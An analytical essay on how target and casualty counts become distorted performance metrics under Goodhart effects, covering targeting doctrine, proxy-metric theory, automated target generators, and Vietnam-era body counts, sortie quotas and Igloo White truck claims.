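# Target counts as performance metrics and Goodhart effects in automated target generation

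## Targets, counts and Goodhart's law

Armed forces count things such as enemy soldiers killed, flights flown, vehicles hit and targets proposed for attack. Commanders use these figures to follow a war they cannot observe in full, and often to judge the units that report them. According to Goodhart's law, a maxim from monetary economics, a measure stops being a reliable guide once people come under pressure to raise it. The maxim is relevant when commanders judge the people who propose targets by how many they propose.

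The question matters more now that software can search surveillance data and propose possible targets faster than analysts can. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026), in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. They warn that setting goals for the number of targets in a given time may make a force more lethal while displacing the judgement they consider necessary to win a war. Whether they are right depends on what a target count measures, which depends on how an object or a person becomes a target.

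### From objective to strike

Most military targeting happens before anyone aims a weapon. The targeting cycle in the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases. It begins with a campaign objective, which is the result the commander wants from the campaign, and guidance on priorities, what forces may do to which targets, and who may approve targets.

Next a targeting cell, the staff that finds, researches and nominates targets, studies the adversary as a set of systems. An air-defence network, for instance, consists of radars, missile sites, airfields, fuel, munitions and crews, and the cell looks for the parts whose loss would do most to stop the network from working. It opens a file on each candidate and gathers intelligence until the file meets a set standard. Intelligence agencies may then vet the candidate. The Joint Chiefs leave this step optional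 because vetting every candidate would overload the analysts and leave them too little time for the riskiest cases. A validation board checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the candidate passes, it joins the list of validated targets. Researched targets that nobody has yet struck make up a target bank.

Commands nominate targets from that stock for a given period. A nomination is a formal proposal to add an object or person to the list of things to strike. Staff merge the nominations into one list in order of priority. If there are more targets than the available aircraft and munitions can strike, staff draw a line on the list where they expect resources to run out. The commander approves the list, planners match weapons to targets, and units carry out the strikes. Assessors then try to establish whether each strike had the intended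 effect, and their findings inform the next round. Targets that turn up during operations go through a shortened version of the same steps, with less information on file.

"The number of targets" can mean the files that a cell has opened, the candidates that a board has validated, the nominations for a given day, the entries above the cut line, or the strikes. A cell can double the number of files it opens without adding any useful strikes.

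A count also gives every target equal weight, although the Joint Chiefs hold that targets differ in importance. In their view, a target's importance depends on what it might contribute to the commander's objectives, and most of that comes from its relation to other targets in the same system. They caution that removing one seemingly isolated target from a list can make the rest of the list ineffective, and so warn against "simply servicing a list of targets". Suppose an army depends on ten bridges over a river. Destroying nine may achieve almost nothing until the tenth is also destroyed, yet the count records ten equal successes.

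### Output and outcome measures

An output measure (in doctrine, a "measure of performance") counts what a unit did, while an outcome measure (a "measure of effectiveness") tracks whether the campaign got closer to its objective. The ALSSA Center's *Operation Assessment* (2026), a joint manual of the US Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Air Force and Space Force, gives examples of both from an imagined fight around a "City A". The number of sorties, or single aircraft missions, against approved targets is an output measure, and the number of improvised bombs on the main supply route is a possible outcome measure.

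The number of sorties can rise without any fall in the number of bombs. The manual lists the possible reasons: the force did the wrong task, the force did the right task badly, or the enemy found a way to counter it. It also describes choosing the right output measures as "typically simple" and choosing the right outcome measures as "typically challenging".

Commanders end up tracking outputs partly because they are easier to measure than outcomes. A squadron knows by evening how many sorties it flew, because the count comes from its own log, and it can raise the count tomorrow by flying more. An outcome measure needs a baseline from before the operation, repeated observation afterwards, and usually somebody else's intelligence. In the manual's example of a naval headquarters, the operations staff track outputs while an intelligence centre collects data on outcomes. Even an exact outcome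 figure can be ambiguous. Fewer clashes with enemy patrols may mean that the enemy has lost, or that he has pulled back to wait. A general who has to report every week, and who wants to hold subordinates responsible for things they control, has legitimate reasons to ask for outputs.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The trouble starts when the figure becomes a target. Thomas and Uminsky recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020) that several central banks tried in the early 1970s to control inflation by steering a monetary measure that had kept a stable relationship with it. In most cases the relationship broke down once the bank adopted the measure. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, told a conference in Sydney in 1975 that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control.

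Goodhart's own account, reposted as *goodharts law* (2018), describes the law as a humorous throwaway line. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years would have disturbed any monetary relationship, but the breakdown seemed most extreme in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. A 1986 discussion paper of the Reserve Bank of Australia, *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, cites research by Andersen that found a similar pattern across a range of developed economies, where the money measure that policy targeted behaved differently from the measures it did not target. That comparison separates the effect of targeting from the effect of a turbulent period, and it is seldom available in war.

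Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, put more of the blame on people. Campbell's law holds that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write that Campbell's law arguably has precedence over Goodhart's.

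The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that when a measure becomes a target, it "ceases to be a good measure". "Target" here means a figure to reach. A targeting cell with a quota has a target in this sense as well as targets in the military sense.

### How the link breaks

None of these sayings includes a mechanism, but Manheim and Garrabrant describe four. They use "Goodhart effect" to mean that optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic model, a decision-maker cares about a goal *G* but sees only a measure *M*, and accepts anything with an *M* at or above a threshold *c*.

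Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a measure is imperfect. Let the score *M* equal true worth *G* plus noise. A very high score is probably due partly to luck, so the candidate's true worth tends to be lower than its score. If worth and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points above average in true worth. So if an analyst's checklist ranks houses by how likely they are to be command posts, several of the top twenty will be there because errors raised their scores. Choosing by score is still better than choosing at random, but only a perfect measure would avoid the effect.

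Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the metric's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant cite a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can withstand. In targeting, the number of phone contacts might help identify commanders among people with a moderate number of contacts, but the person with the most contacts in the city might be a taxi dispatcher.

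In the causal variant, the decision-maker acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and the action breaks the relationship between the measure and the goal. Good intelligence produces both plentiful nominations and successful strikes, so a headquarters will see the two rise together. If it then orders more nominations, it will get them without having any more intelligence than before.

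The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. A cell that earns credit per nomination can enter one compound as four buildings. An enemy who learns that radio signals attract strikes can set out transmitters as decoys. Manheim and Garrabrant connect behaviour like the cell's, a response to an incentive, with the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and so led people to breed them.

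The variants often occur together and can look alike from outside, since nominations go up and results do not. Their remedies have little in common, however. Better sensors reduce noise but do not stop a cell from splitting compounds into separate targets. A quota can also affect the threshold directly, because a staff with too few candidates above *c* can meet the quota by lowering *c*.

### Rewarded and unrewarded work

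A count can do harm even when nobody cheats. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Incentive pay then makes the worker try harder, but it also shifts attention from one duty to another. They cite critics of proposals to tie teachers' pay to pupils' test scores, who feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach whatever the test covered. In general, they find that the harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for the worker's time.

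Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest case is a builder remodeling a house for an owner who can measure punctuality but not care, courtesy or good advice, without which the job is worth nothing to the owner. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the builder is content to do a certain amount of work for a flat fee and does not mind how he divides his effort, so he will divide it as the owner likes. If the owner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the builder will put all his effort into being punctual, because an hour of care is as much work as an hour of hurrying and earns him no bonus. The best contract is therefore a flat fee with no bonus, even if the builder does not mind financial risk.

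A targeting cell is in a similar position to the builder. Its nominations are easy to count. Checking whether a family has moved back into a house, dropping an outdated target, and asking whether a strike would serve the campaign are not counted, and each takes hours that could have gone into the next nomination. This is only an analogy, since officers are not paid per nomination, but promotion, praise and a superior's displeasure can influence them as a bonus would.

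The result also rests on assumptions that a real targeting cell may not meet. Sometimes one task makes another easier. Analysts who research many sites in a district may learn who lives there, and if they do, rewarding the measured work also helps the unmeasured work. Piece rates can work when employers inspect quality closely, and Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that factories that use piece rates often inspect carefully. In their model, employers do best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another. A validation board separate from the targeting cell divides the work this way, and it protects the checking as long as nobody judges the board by how many targets it approves.

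### In the staff and in the software

Goodhart effects can arise in an organisation or in an algorithm, and the difference becomes important once software helps find targets.

The organisational kind arises when superiors judge their staff by a count. Thomas and Uminsky summarise a civilian example from Bevan and Hood's research on England's health service in the 2000s, when the government set waiting-time goals for emergency departments. Official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, which is the diversion of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. Others changed little but the figure by putting stretchers in hallways and calling them beds.

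Goodhart effects in algorithms can arise without anyone trying to look good. An automated generator is software that ranks or proposes candidate targets from data. If the software learns from examples, its makers train it by adjusting the model until a numerical measure of its error is as low as they can get it. Thomas and Uminsky point out that the measure is then the target by definition. They cite a study of medical records by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, in which the apparent predictors of a future stroke included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies. None of these makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records showed who had been diagnosed with a stroke, which requires seeing a doctor, so the model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care.

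A generator trained on past approvals could go wrong in the same way. Analysts approved targets they had some reason to look at, in places that sensors covered, under the rules in force that month. The label "approved" does not show whether the strike served the campaign. Software that predicted these labels perfectly would repeat the old targeting cell's habits and blind spots.

Fixing one kind of effect can leave the other in place. If a commander abolishes the count, the cell loses its motive to pad the list, but the software still favors whatever its training data rewarded. If engineers retrain the software on a better label, a commander who wants a hundred targets by morning can still have the threshold lowered until the list is full. In that case, the software may be working exactly as its makers intended, and the damage comes from quota pressure, meaning any formal or informal demand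 for a given number of targets. Bad targets on a machine-generated list are therefore not enough to show whether the software or quota pressure is at fault.

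## Body counts in the Vietnam ground war, 1965–1973

The body count, the number of enemy dead that American and allied troops reported after a fight, became the most notorious measure of whether the United States was winning the Vietnam War. No software chose targets for the infantry, so any harm the count did came from how the army used it.

American ground troops entered the war in strength in 1965, on the side of the South Vietnamese government. They faced regular units of the North Vietnamese army and southern guerrillas known as the Viet Cong. There was no front line, so taking ground did not show that either side was winning. *No Sure Victory*, a dissertation by Daddis (2009), contrasts this with Normandy in 1944, where commanders could see progress in the ground they took.

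### The crossover point

In *The War in Numbers*, Moïse connects the body count to the strategy of attrition, which meant wearing down the communist forces inside South Vietnam. Commanders put much of their hope in attrition because Washington never let them invade North Vietnam or Laos on a large scale. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave that year's goals to General William Westmoreland, who ran MACV, the American headquarters in Saigon. The goals included bringing more of the population into secure areas and inflicting losses as fast as the communists could put men into the field. Westmoreland thought attrition had to come first.

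Planners called the moment when losses overtook replacements the crossover point. Let *L* be the number of men the communists lose in a month, and *R* the number they add by recruiting in the South and sending troops from the North. Their strength shrinks whenever

*L* > *R*

Besides bodies counted on the battlefield, *L* included prisoners, defectors and men who later died of wounds. MACV estimated some of these from the body count. It assumed that for every 100 counted dead, another 28 men would die of their wounds or never fight again, and by 1967 it had raised that figure to 35.

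Estimated losses could change a good deal while the body count stayed the same. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) collects the reports of the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, which McNamara used as a check on the armed services. In February 1967 the office lowered its multiplier for deaths from wounds, stopped assuming one unrecorded deserter for each recorded defector, and cut its figure for prisoners, which had included innocent civilians. Its estimate of communist losses in 1966 fell from about 2,280 a week to about 1,730, with a body count of 1,070 a week in both versions.

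For the count to show progress, all of the following had to be true:

- The reported number rose and fell with the number of enemy soldiers who died.
- American commanders could increase enemy losses by fighting more.
- The communists could not find enough replacements to keep up.
- The communists would give up, or lose their hold on the villages, as their forces shrank.
- The United States could bear its own losses for long enough to see this happen.

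Body counts did not have to be exact to show the trend in enemy losses. If every unit had always doubled its figures, the trend would still have been right. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 6 b*, from the Defense Department's secret history of the war, accepts that the figures were too high but calls the bias "reasonably consistent". This defence is fair only if the pressure to exaggerate was about the same in every unit and every year.

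### How units counted

After a fight, troops searched for bodies where they could, and the unit radioed in a number. The responsible commander also had to write a report after every significant operation. The Systems Analysis office listed several reasons the number might be too low. The communists made great efforts to carry away their dead, jungle and swamp hid bodies, snipers made searching dangerous, and artillery and bombs killed people in places that nobody inspected. The office said the number might also be too high, because officers were under strong pressure to estimate, and perhaps to exaggerate, when the result of a battle looked poor.

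Daddis adds double counting and "possible kills" to the sources of error. According to Moïse, officers commonly counted civilians caught in the crossfire as enemy troops, or made figures up. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, said that superiors radioed after a battle to ask for his body count. When he said he did not know it, they told him to make one up, and eventually he would give a number such as 250 to get rid of them.

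A headquarters could not easily detect an invented figure. Thayer's colleagues reviewed the reports on 77 American operations from 1966, which listed 9,458 claimed enemy casualties, counting both bodies and prisoners. They could tell from the text how the casualties had occurred in only 38 per cent of cases. The rest were not necessarily false, since a tired officer might leave out the details, but nobody could confirm them from the reports alone.

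Officers and units had incentives to report high body counts. Moïse writes that an officer who did not report a high count damaged his chances of promotion and could lose his command. An obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), recounts a colonel telling a general that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general replied that brigade commanders were not hard to find. Units also had reputations to consider, and in 1969 the 9th Infantry Division's magazine boasted of the largest monthly body count of any American division in the war.

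However, the pressure varied. General Frederick Weyand, who commanded the 25th Infantry Division, told an interviewer quoted by HistoryNet that he did not know his division's body count and "didn't care a hell of a lot". These differences are a problem for the defence in the *Pentagon Papers*, because if one division pads its reports and another does not, a headquarters that compares them will reward the padding.

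### What the generals thought

The best evidence on how senior officers saw the count comes from Douglas Kinnard, who had been a general in Vietnam and then retrained as a political scientist. In September 1974 he sent a 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who, according to War Room, the Army War College's online journal, had held commands in South Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. About two-thirds replied. The World of Books description of Kinnard's book gives the rate as 67 per cent, while *Review of The War Managers (1977) by Douglas Kinnard* (Old Hickory's Weblog, 2007) gives 64. Kinnard also interviewed twenty of the generals.

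In the survey, 61 per cent of respondents said the body count was exaggerated. Kinnard later told the *Washington Post* that they had called it "grossly exaggerated", but the wording of the answer seems to have been "often inflated", as History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* reports. Daddis reports that 55 per cent of respondents considered the kill ratio, the number of enemy dead for each American or allied death, a misleading way to estimate progress. Some wrote angry comments, including one general who called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of the Army" and another who wrote that many commanders had lied to avoid losing their posts.

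The generals gave these opinions after American troops had left, when they might have wanted to blame the system for the outcome. But they had also run the system and won promotion in it, which gave them reason to defend it. They were less critical of the strategy than of the figures. Search and destroy, the practice of sending large units out to find and kill the enemy, was called sound by 38 per cent, sound at first by another 26 per cent, and unsound by 32 per cent. So many of the generals who distrusted the count must have accepted, at least for a time, the kind of war it was meant to measure. The survey cannot establish how large the exaggeration was.

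### Operation Speedy Express

The 9th Infantry Division fought Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, a crowded farming region, from December 1968 to May 1969. Major General Julian Ewell, who defended the use of body counts, commanded the division for much of that time. According to Nick Turse's report for Type Investigations (2008), the operation was part of a rush to bring the delta's population under the South Vietnamese government's control during the Paris peace talks. The division claimed 10,899 enemy dead. It lost 267 Americans and captured 748 weapons.

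That is about 41 enemy dead for each American, compared with about 6 to 1 for all US units between late 1966 and the spring of 1968. It is also less than one captured weapon for every fourteen bodies, although the guerrillas were well armed. Neither ratio proves anything alone, because Marine patrols that hid and called in artillery had claimed 36 enemy dead or captured for each man they lost, and survivors of a fight can carry off the weapons of the dead.

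Kevin Buckley, who investigated the operation for *Newsweek*, heard another explanation. A senior officer of the division told him that helicopter crews often caught unarmed enemies in open fields. Villagers told him that these people were farmers at work. In June 1972, NZPA-Reuter's *Mekong Toll* summarised a *Newsweek* article which concluded that American firepower had killed as many as 5,000 civilians. The Army's Inspector General later estimated, in a report that stayed secret for decades, that perhaps 5,000 to 7,000 civilians had died.

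It is unclear how many of these people the division included in its count of 10,899 enemy dead. If it included 5,000, nearly half of the reported enemy dead were civilians. The operation was supposed to win control of a population, so each civilian death it counted would have raised the measure while working against the objective. A commander who tried harder to raise the count could therefore do more damage to the campaign while reporting more success.

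### Who started the fighting

Even if every unit had counted honestly, the strategy still required American commanders to be able to raise enemy losses by fighting more, and the Systems Analysis office doubted that they could. Its director, Alain Enthoven, and K. Wayne Smith later wrote *How much is enough?*, a book about the Pentagon in these years that includes a chapter on the problems of managing defence in wartime.

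The office first studied 56 firefights from 1966 that involved at least a platoon, a unit of a few dozen men. Communist forces attacked or ambushed the Americans in 37 of them. In another 7, communist forces waiting in hidden positions surprised American units that were moving against them. The office concluded that the communists had held the initiative in 44 of the 56 fights, or 79 per cent.

A later, larger study covered 68 engagements between October 1966 and May 1968 that Army historians had described in detail. The communists had the initiative in 46 of these, or 68 per cent, and those 46 accounted for 77 per cent of the communist dead and 84 per cent of the American dead. The result depends partly on how the analysts classified the engagements. They credited the communists with the initiative in 14 cases where an American unit advanced on a concealed enemy, because the enemy could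 have slipped away. Without those 14, the communists had the initiative in 47 per cent of the 68 engagements. But communist attacks and ambushes still accounted for 63 per cent of communist deaths, which the communists could have avoided by not attacking.

The analysts also compared monthly figures from January 1966 to June 1968. Changes in the number of communist attacks accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in communist deaths and 87 per cent of the variation in American deaths. The number of large allied operations that met the enemy accounted for only 7 and 10 per cent, respectively. So the communists could cut their losses by attacking less, and a high count might mean they were on the offensive.

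The Army Staff called this analysis fallacious. It reasonably objected that the number of operations was a poor measure of allied effort, because an operation with a dozen fights counted the same as an operation with one. When the analysts instead counted the days that allied battalions spent on operations, these accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in communist deaths. The analysts replied that the reporting system also had a bias in the other direction, because it credited every fight in the area of an allied operation to the allies, whoever had started it.

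The analysts' follow-up found a different pattern later in the war. Between July 1968 and November 1969, large allied operations accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in communist deaths, and communist attacks for 77 per cent. These shares overlap because fighting by one side usually goes with fighting by the other. The analysts thought the initiative might be shifting to the Americans, who had changed their tactics against a weakened enemy. Reporting practices could also explain the result, since the deaths in these calculations came mainly from body counts. If units reported a good number whenever they went on an operation, the count would follow operations more closely even if nothing had changed on the battlefield.

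### How accurate was the total?

One argument for counting bodies was that there was no better measure. Westmoreland's intelligence chief, Phillip Davidson, said that to find the attrition rate, "enemy bodies had to be counted". Moïse notes that the numbers of weapons each side captured were much more reliable than those for enemy casualties, but captured weapons didn't measure deaths. Other counts caused trouble too. In 1964 American advisers began to judge South Vietnamese coastal patrols by how many fishing boats they searched, so the patrols went where there were the most boats instead of where they were most likely to find guerrillas.

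The total was not necessarily far off. Moïse argues that inflated body counts did not seriously exaggerate communist losses overall, because bombing and artillery killed many men out of sight and disease killed others. He thinks these uncounted deaths at least roughly balanced the false claims. After the war, the Vietnamese government stated that the communist forces had lost 1.1 million dead and 300,000 missing. The Americans claimed 851,000 killed in action between 1965 and 1972. The comparison is loose, because the Vietnamese figures are round numbers, cover a longer war and may include deaths from every cause, but they do not support the idea that the Americans invented most of the dead.

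A wartime attempt to check the figure was less conclusive. MACV used 70 captured documents, mostly account books, supply records and notebooks, to estimate the share of a unit that died each month. Applied to the whole communist force, this gave about 58,000 deaths for 1966, close to the body count of 55,524. The Systems Analysis office then noticed that MACV had treated each document as covering one month, when the average was about four. Its corrected estimate was roughly 44,000, a fifth below the body count. Only 24 of the documents mentioned any deaths, so neither estimate deserves much confidence.

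Even if Moïse is right that the errors cancelled out, they did so only in the national total. The deaths that went uncounted were caused by bombing, while officers who needed higher counts invented deaths in their reports. MACV could have had a nearly correct national figure and still misjudged which units were fighting well, and the unit figures affected careers.

### A right number and a lost war

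A correct value for *L* would not have shown whether the crossover point was near, because that also depended on *R*. The Systems Analysis office estimated that communist combat units lost about 44,900 men in 1966, including deserters and prisoners. Those units still grew by 20,600 that year, so they must have taken in about 65,500 men, about 46 percent more than they lost. *NIE 14.3-66* (1966), a joint estimate by American intelligence agencies, forecast that communist regular forces would grow by about 50,000 in 1966 and could keep growing in 1967 if attrition continued in the same proportion.

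Estimates of enemy strength could have revealed this to the public, but MACV's leaders pressed for low ones. In 1967 MACV's official total was just under 300,000, while the evidence pointed to well over 400,000. Westmoreland worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react to a higher figure, and he blocked an early attempt to correct the total. Davidson told his officers that headquarters would not accept a total above the one already in the newspapers. In October MACV removed part-time militias and political organisers from the total, which fell to 235,852. When the communists launched the Tet Offensive at the end of January 1968, MACV's records showed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July MACV had revised the January figure to 93,501. MACV was therefore encouraging high counts of enemy deaths and low estimates of enemy strength, both of which made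 the crossover point look closer.

A later estimate, *SNIE 14.3-69* (1969), found that heavy casualties had reduced the communists' effectiveness and that their position in South Vietnam was eroding, although they had kept up their numbers. But these losses did not make Hanoi give up. The political scientist Mueller concluded that, relative to population, the communists accepted military losses almost without precedent in modern history. The American strategy assumed that enough losses would make them give up, but body counts could not show how many that would take.

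A high body count also did not mean that the government had gained control of the villages. In Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, American units near the Cambodian border reported inflicting 1,016 casualties on a Viet Cong division, which delighted their commander. The division withdrew towards Cambodia but returned after the Americans left. Daddis writes that its political hold on the province was unbroken.

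Daddis thinks that more than the body count misled the Army. MACV also tracked roads, bases, defections, hamlet security and much else, and in his view it collected so much that it "measured everything and, in a real sense, measured nothing". The deeper problem was that its officers never agreed on whether their main task was to destroy enemy units or to protect the population, so they had no settled objective for judging any of the figures. The Army Staff told the Systems Analysis office in 1967 that attrition was not conclusive evidence of progress and that population security was a better measure. General Creighton Abrams, who took over from Westmoreland in 1968, agreed, but according to Daddis he never revised MACV's measures to match.

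## Sorties, trucks and scored hamlets in the Vietnam air war, 1965–1972

Airmen in Vietnam could seldom count the dead, so the air services counted flights, tons of bombs and, over Laos, trucks. In South Vietnam, a computer also graded hamlets for security, and the grades influenced where bombs fell. Decades later, researchers used the surviving records of those grades to estimate whether the bombing had helped or hurt the campaign.

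### Sorties

American aircraft flew 3.4 million combat sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in Southeast Asia between 1965 and 1972. Dell and Querubin note in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2017) that the Air Force favoured two measures of output, sorties flown and tonnage dropped.

Accounts of Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, often say that the Air Force and the Navy competed to fly the most sorties. Some add that aircraft took off with part loads during a bomb shortage in 1966 to keep the totals up. The incentive makes this plausible, but the motive is hard to establish because a commander who was short of bombs might have had tactical reasons to spread them over more aircraft. Showing that he did it to keep up the total would take something like an order that fixed the sortie rate regardless of the bombs in stock.

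The evidence of a quota is firmer in South Vietnam. Dell and Querubin draw on wartime Pentagon studies which found that more than half of the air attacks there did not respond to real-time intelligence. Corps commanders planned most of these attacks in advance, using a quota of sorties that headquarters had already allotted. Before 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions to allocate a sortie. As the air war grew, the military shortened this procedure so that planners could allocate more sorties. A sortie quota is not quite a target quota, but planners still had to find a target for each sortie.

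Routine could also keep the number of flights up after they had stopped achieving much. From 1968 to 1972 American aircraft bombed the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through southern Laos that supplied communist forces in the South. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, reports that Colonel William Skliar, who ran the control centre for these strikes in 1970–71, complained that the Air Force bombed much the same choke points every dry season. The North Vietnamese therefore knew where to put their repair crews and anti-aircraft guns, and the trucks kept moving. Planners also tended to schedule daytime sorties so that aircraft landed when the ground crews changed shifts, which left a gap before the night patrols arrived. Convoys used this gap in 1971–72, but neither problem reduced the number of sorties.

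### From sensor to strike

The Air Force also tried to measure damage in Laos. By 1966 Defense Secretary McNamara had concluded that Rolling Thunder was failing, and he took up a proposal by the Jason Summer Study, a group of scientists, to watch the Ho Chi Minh Trail with electronic sensors. The resulting surveillance system, Igloo White, covered the trail from late 1967 until the end of 1972. According to Correll's *Igloo White*, aircraft dropped 20,000 sensors there, although only a fraction of them worked at any one time.

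The two main kinds of sensor were seismic sensors, which stuck in the ground and picked up vibration, and acoustic sensors, which picked up sound and in some cases hung in trees. Jets dropped them in strings along roads that intelligence officers already knew about. The crews had to fly straight and level over anti-aircraft guns and could not put every sensor exactly where the plan required.

When a truck passed, the sensors sent radio signals to an aircraft circling overhead, which relayed them to Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand. A unit there, Task Force Alpha, fed them into an IBM 360/65 computer. Analysts could learn little from a single signal, but if the sensors in a string went off one after another, they could work out a convoy's direction, its speed and roughly how many trucks it had. A general who watched the centre at work in the 1970–71 season judged that it was locating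 and tracking traffic with a delay of less than five minutes.

Task Force Alpha then had two main ways to arrange an attack. It could radio an advisory to a gunship (a transport aircraft fitted with guns and night sensors) or to a forward air controller (a pilot who looked for targets and directed other aircraft to them). Aircrew then usually tried to find the trucks before firing. In the other method, Commando Bolt, staff used a convoy's speed to predict when it would reach a chosen point on the road, and jets bombed its coordinates by radio navigation, often in the dark.

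Major General Alton Slay, who ran operations at Seventh Air Force, the campaign's headquarters, was unimpressed by the second method. He doubted that anyone could prove "that we killed a single truck with the Commando Bolt operation". The sensors might have timed the convoy correctly, but observers could see only bombs going off in the dark.

### Counting trucks

Most of the truck claims came from gunships. In the dry season of 1970–71, Seventh Air Force first reported 20,926 trucks destroyed or damaged, of which it credited 12,741 to the AC-130, its best gunship. Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing, described a strict rule under which a truck did not count as a kill "if the thing didn't blow or burn". He was sure that his crews had destroyed the trucks they claimed.

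But the total included damaged trucks, for which the standard was necessarily lower. Lieutenant Colonel Vaughn Gallacher, who worked in an air control centre, recalled that in early 1971 the claims approached 10,000 trucks destroyed and a similar number damaged. He called the figures "impossible to prove". The Air Force later tightened its criteria and cut about 1,500 trucks from the season's total, leaving more than 19,000. Over four dry seasons it claimed about 46,000 trucks destroyed or damaged.

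AC-130 crews tried to document their claims on videotape. Fires and explosions often blinded the cameras, and analysts who studied the tapes could confirm no more than half of the reported hits. The unconfirmed hits may still have been real, since a camera can miss a hit, and a truck can survive even a confirmed one. During the same campaign, the commander of a special operations unit suspected that forward air controllers were "telling commanders what they want to hear". The evidence of pressure is weaker than for the body count, but the figures did affect reputations. Seventh Air Force compared aircraft types by trucks claimed per sortie or per hour, and the AC-130's standing as the deadliest truck killer rested largely on such claims.

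The best-known objection came from the CIA. According to Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), an online essay on the history of targeting, the agency reported that one year's claims exceeded the number of trucks thought to exist in all of North Vietnam. The essay is a late retelling, but Nalty quotes similar criticism from General William Momyer, a former commander of Seventh Air Force. Momyer considered the 1970–71 operation the best of its kind up to that time, but said that claims had at times exceeded the enemy's whole truck inventory "by a factor of two".

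The number of trucks reported destroyed or damaged in a year could honestly exceed the number that existed, because mechanics could repair a damaged truck and aircraft could then hit it again. But the claims for destroyed trucks alone, which should count each truck only once, are also hard to believe. Task Force Alpha's own analysts estimated in 1971 that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any given time. If aircraft had destroyed 10,000 trucks there in a season of less than seven months, North Vietnam would have had to replace that whole fleet about three times, but it had imported fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 through 1970.

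North Vietnam ordered many more trucks in 1971, and its total imports almost tripled that year. Nalty thinks Hanoi was more likely preparing for its offensive of March 1972 than replacing its losses on the trail, because the increase was far more than it needed to cover them.

Artificial Bureaucracy relates that daytime reconnaissance flights failed to find the wrecks of all the trucks reported destroyed, and that airmen invented a "Great Laotian Truck Eater" to explain where they had gone. Jungle could have hidden some of the wrecks, but an analyst who relied on that explanation could not have told a hidden wreck from one that never existed.

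### Decoys and double counting

The traffic estimates were also flawed because the sensors responded to sounds or vibrations, and anyone who could produce the right ones could make a convoy appear on the analysts' charts. A North Vietnamese general, Dinh Duc Thieu, said that his side could recognise a sensor drop because the aircraft dived at a shallower angle than on a bombing run and the object seemed to fall more slowly. Once troops knew roughly where the sensors were, they could destroy them, avoid them or trigger them falsely, for example by playing recordings of truck engines. Artificial Bureaucracy adds that they drove animals past the vibration sensors and hung buckets of urine in trees to set off chemical detectors.

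This is the adversarial Goodhart effect, though it is unclear how often the decoys worked. A decoy could draw aircraft away from real convoys and make the trail look busier than it was, but it added to the truck count only if somebody claimed a hit.

Signals from real trucks also misled the analysts. Task Force Alpha assumed that a truck that did not promptly leave a stretch of road had either unloaded or been destroyed. But drivers also stopped for fuel, repairs or more cargo, and when they set off again the system counted them as new traffic. Captain Eugene Taylor checked the computer's records for four nights in March 1971 and concluded that at most 59.5 per cent of a night's activations came from trucks not already counted that night. Analysts could correct for this double counting once they knew about it, but they found it harder to allow for trucks on undiscovered roads, which led to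 undercounting.

These errors affected estimates of how much cargo reached South Vietnam, the figure closest to the campaign's purpose. Seventh Air Force first reported that 11.7 per cent of the 60,158 tons that entered Laos in the 1970–71 season had got through. Momyer later put the share at about a quarter. Thomas Thayer, the Pentagon analyst, thought that more than two-thirds of the cargo sent down the trail reached the battlefield. Major General George Keegan, Seventh Air Force's head of intelligence in 1968–69, said that air power could impede "maybe 10 to 15 percent" of the enemy's logistics. The estimates did not all cover the same years, but differences in timing are unlikely to explain a range from about 12 per cent getting through to more than 85.

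### Why the doubts changed so little

Artificial Bureaucracy is nearly right that the system's output was the only measure of its performance, but it overstates its case in arguing that nobody outside the system had the standing to challenge the figures. The CIA, a senior general and officers inside the campaign all challenged them. They could show that the count was probably too high, but they could not supply a better one.

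Few people could check the results of the bombing on the ground, because the Ho Chi Minh Trail ran through jungle that North Vietnamese troops held, and by 1971 American law barred US ground troops from Laos. The CIA sent small teams to watch the roads, but by the last season they mainly watched those leading out of a single mountain pass. A Defense Department review group concluded that bombing had destroyed supplies and delayed deliveries since 1965. It could not measure how much had been lost, how long the delays were or what difference they made to the enemy, and it recommended that the bombing continue.

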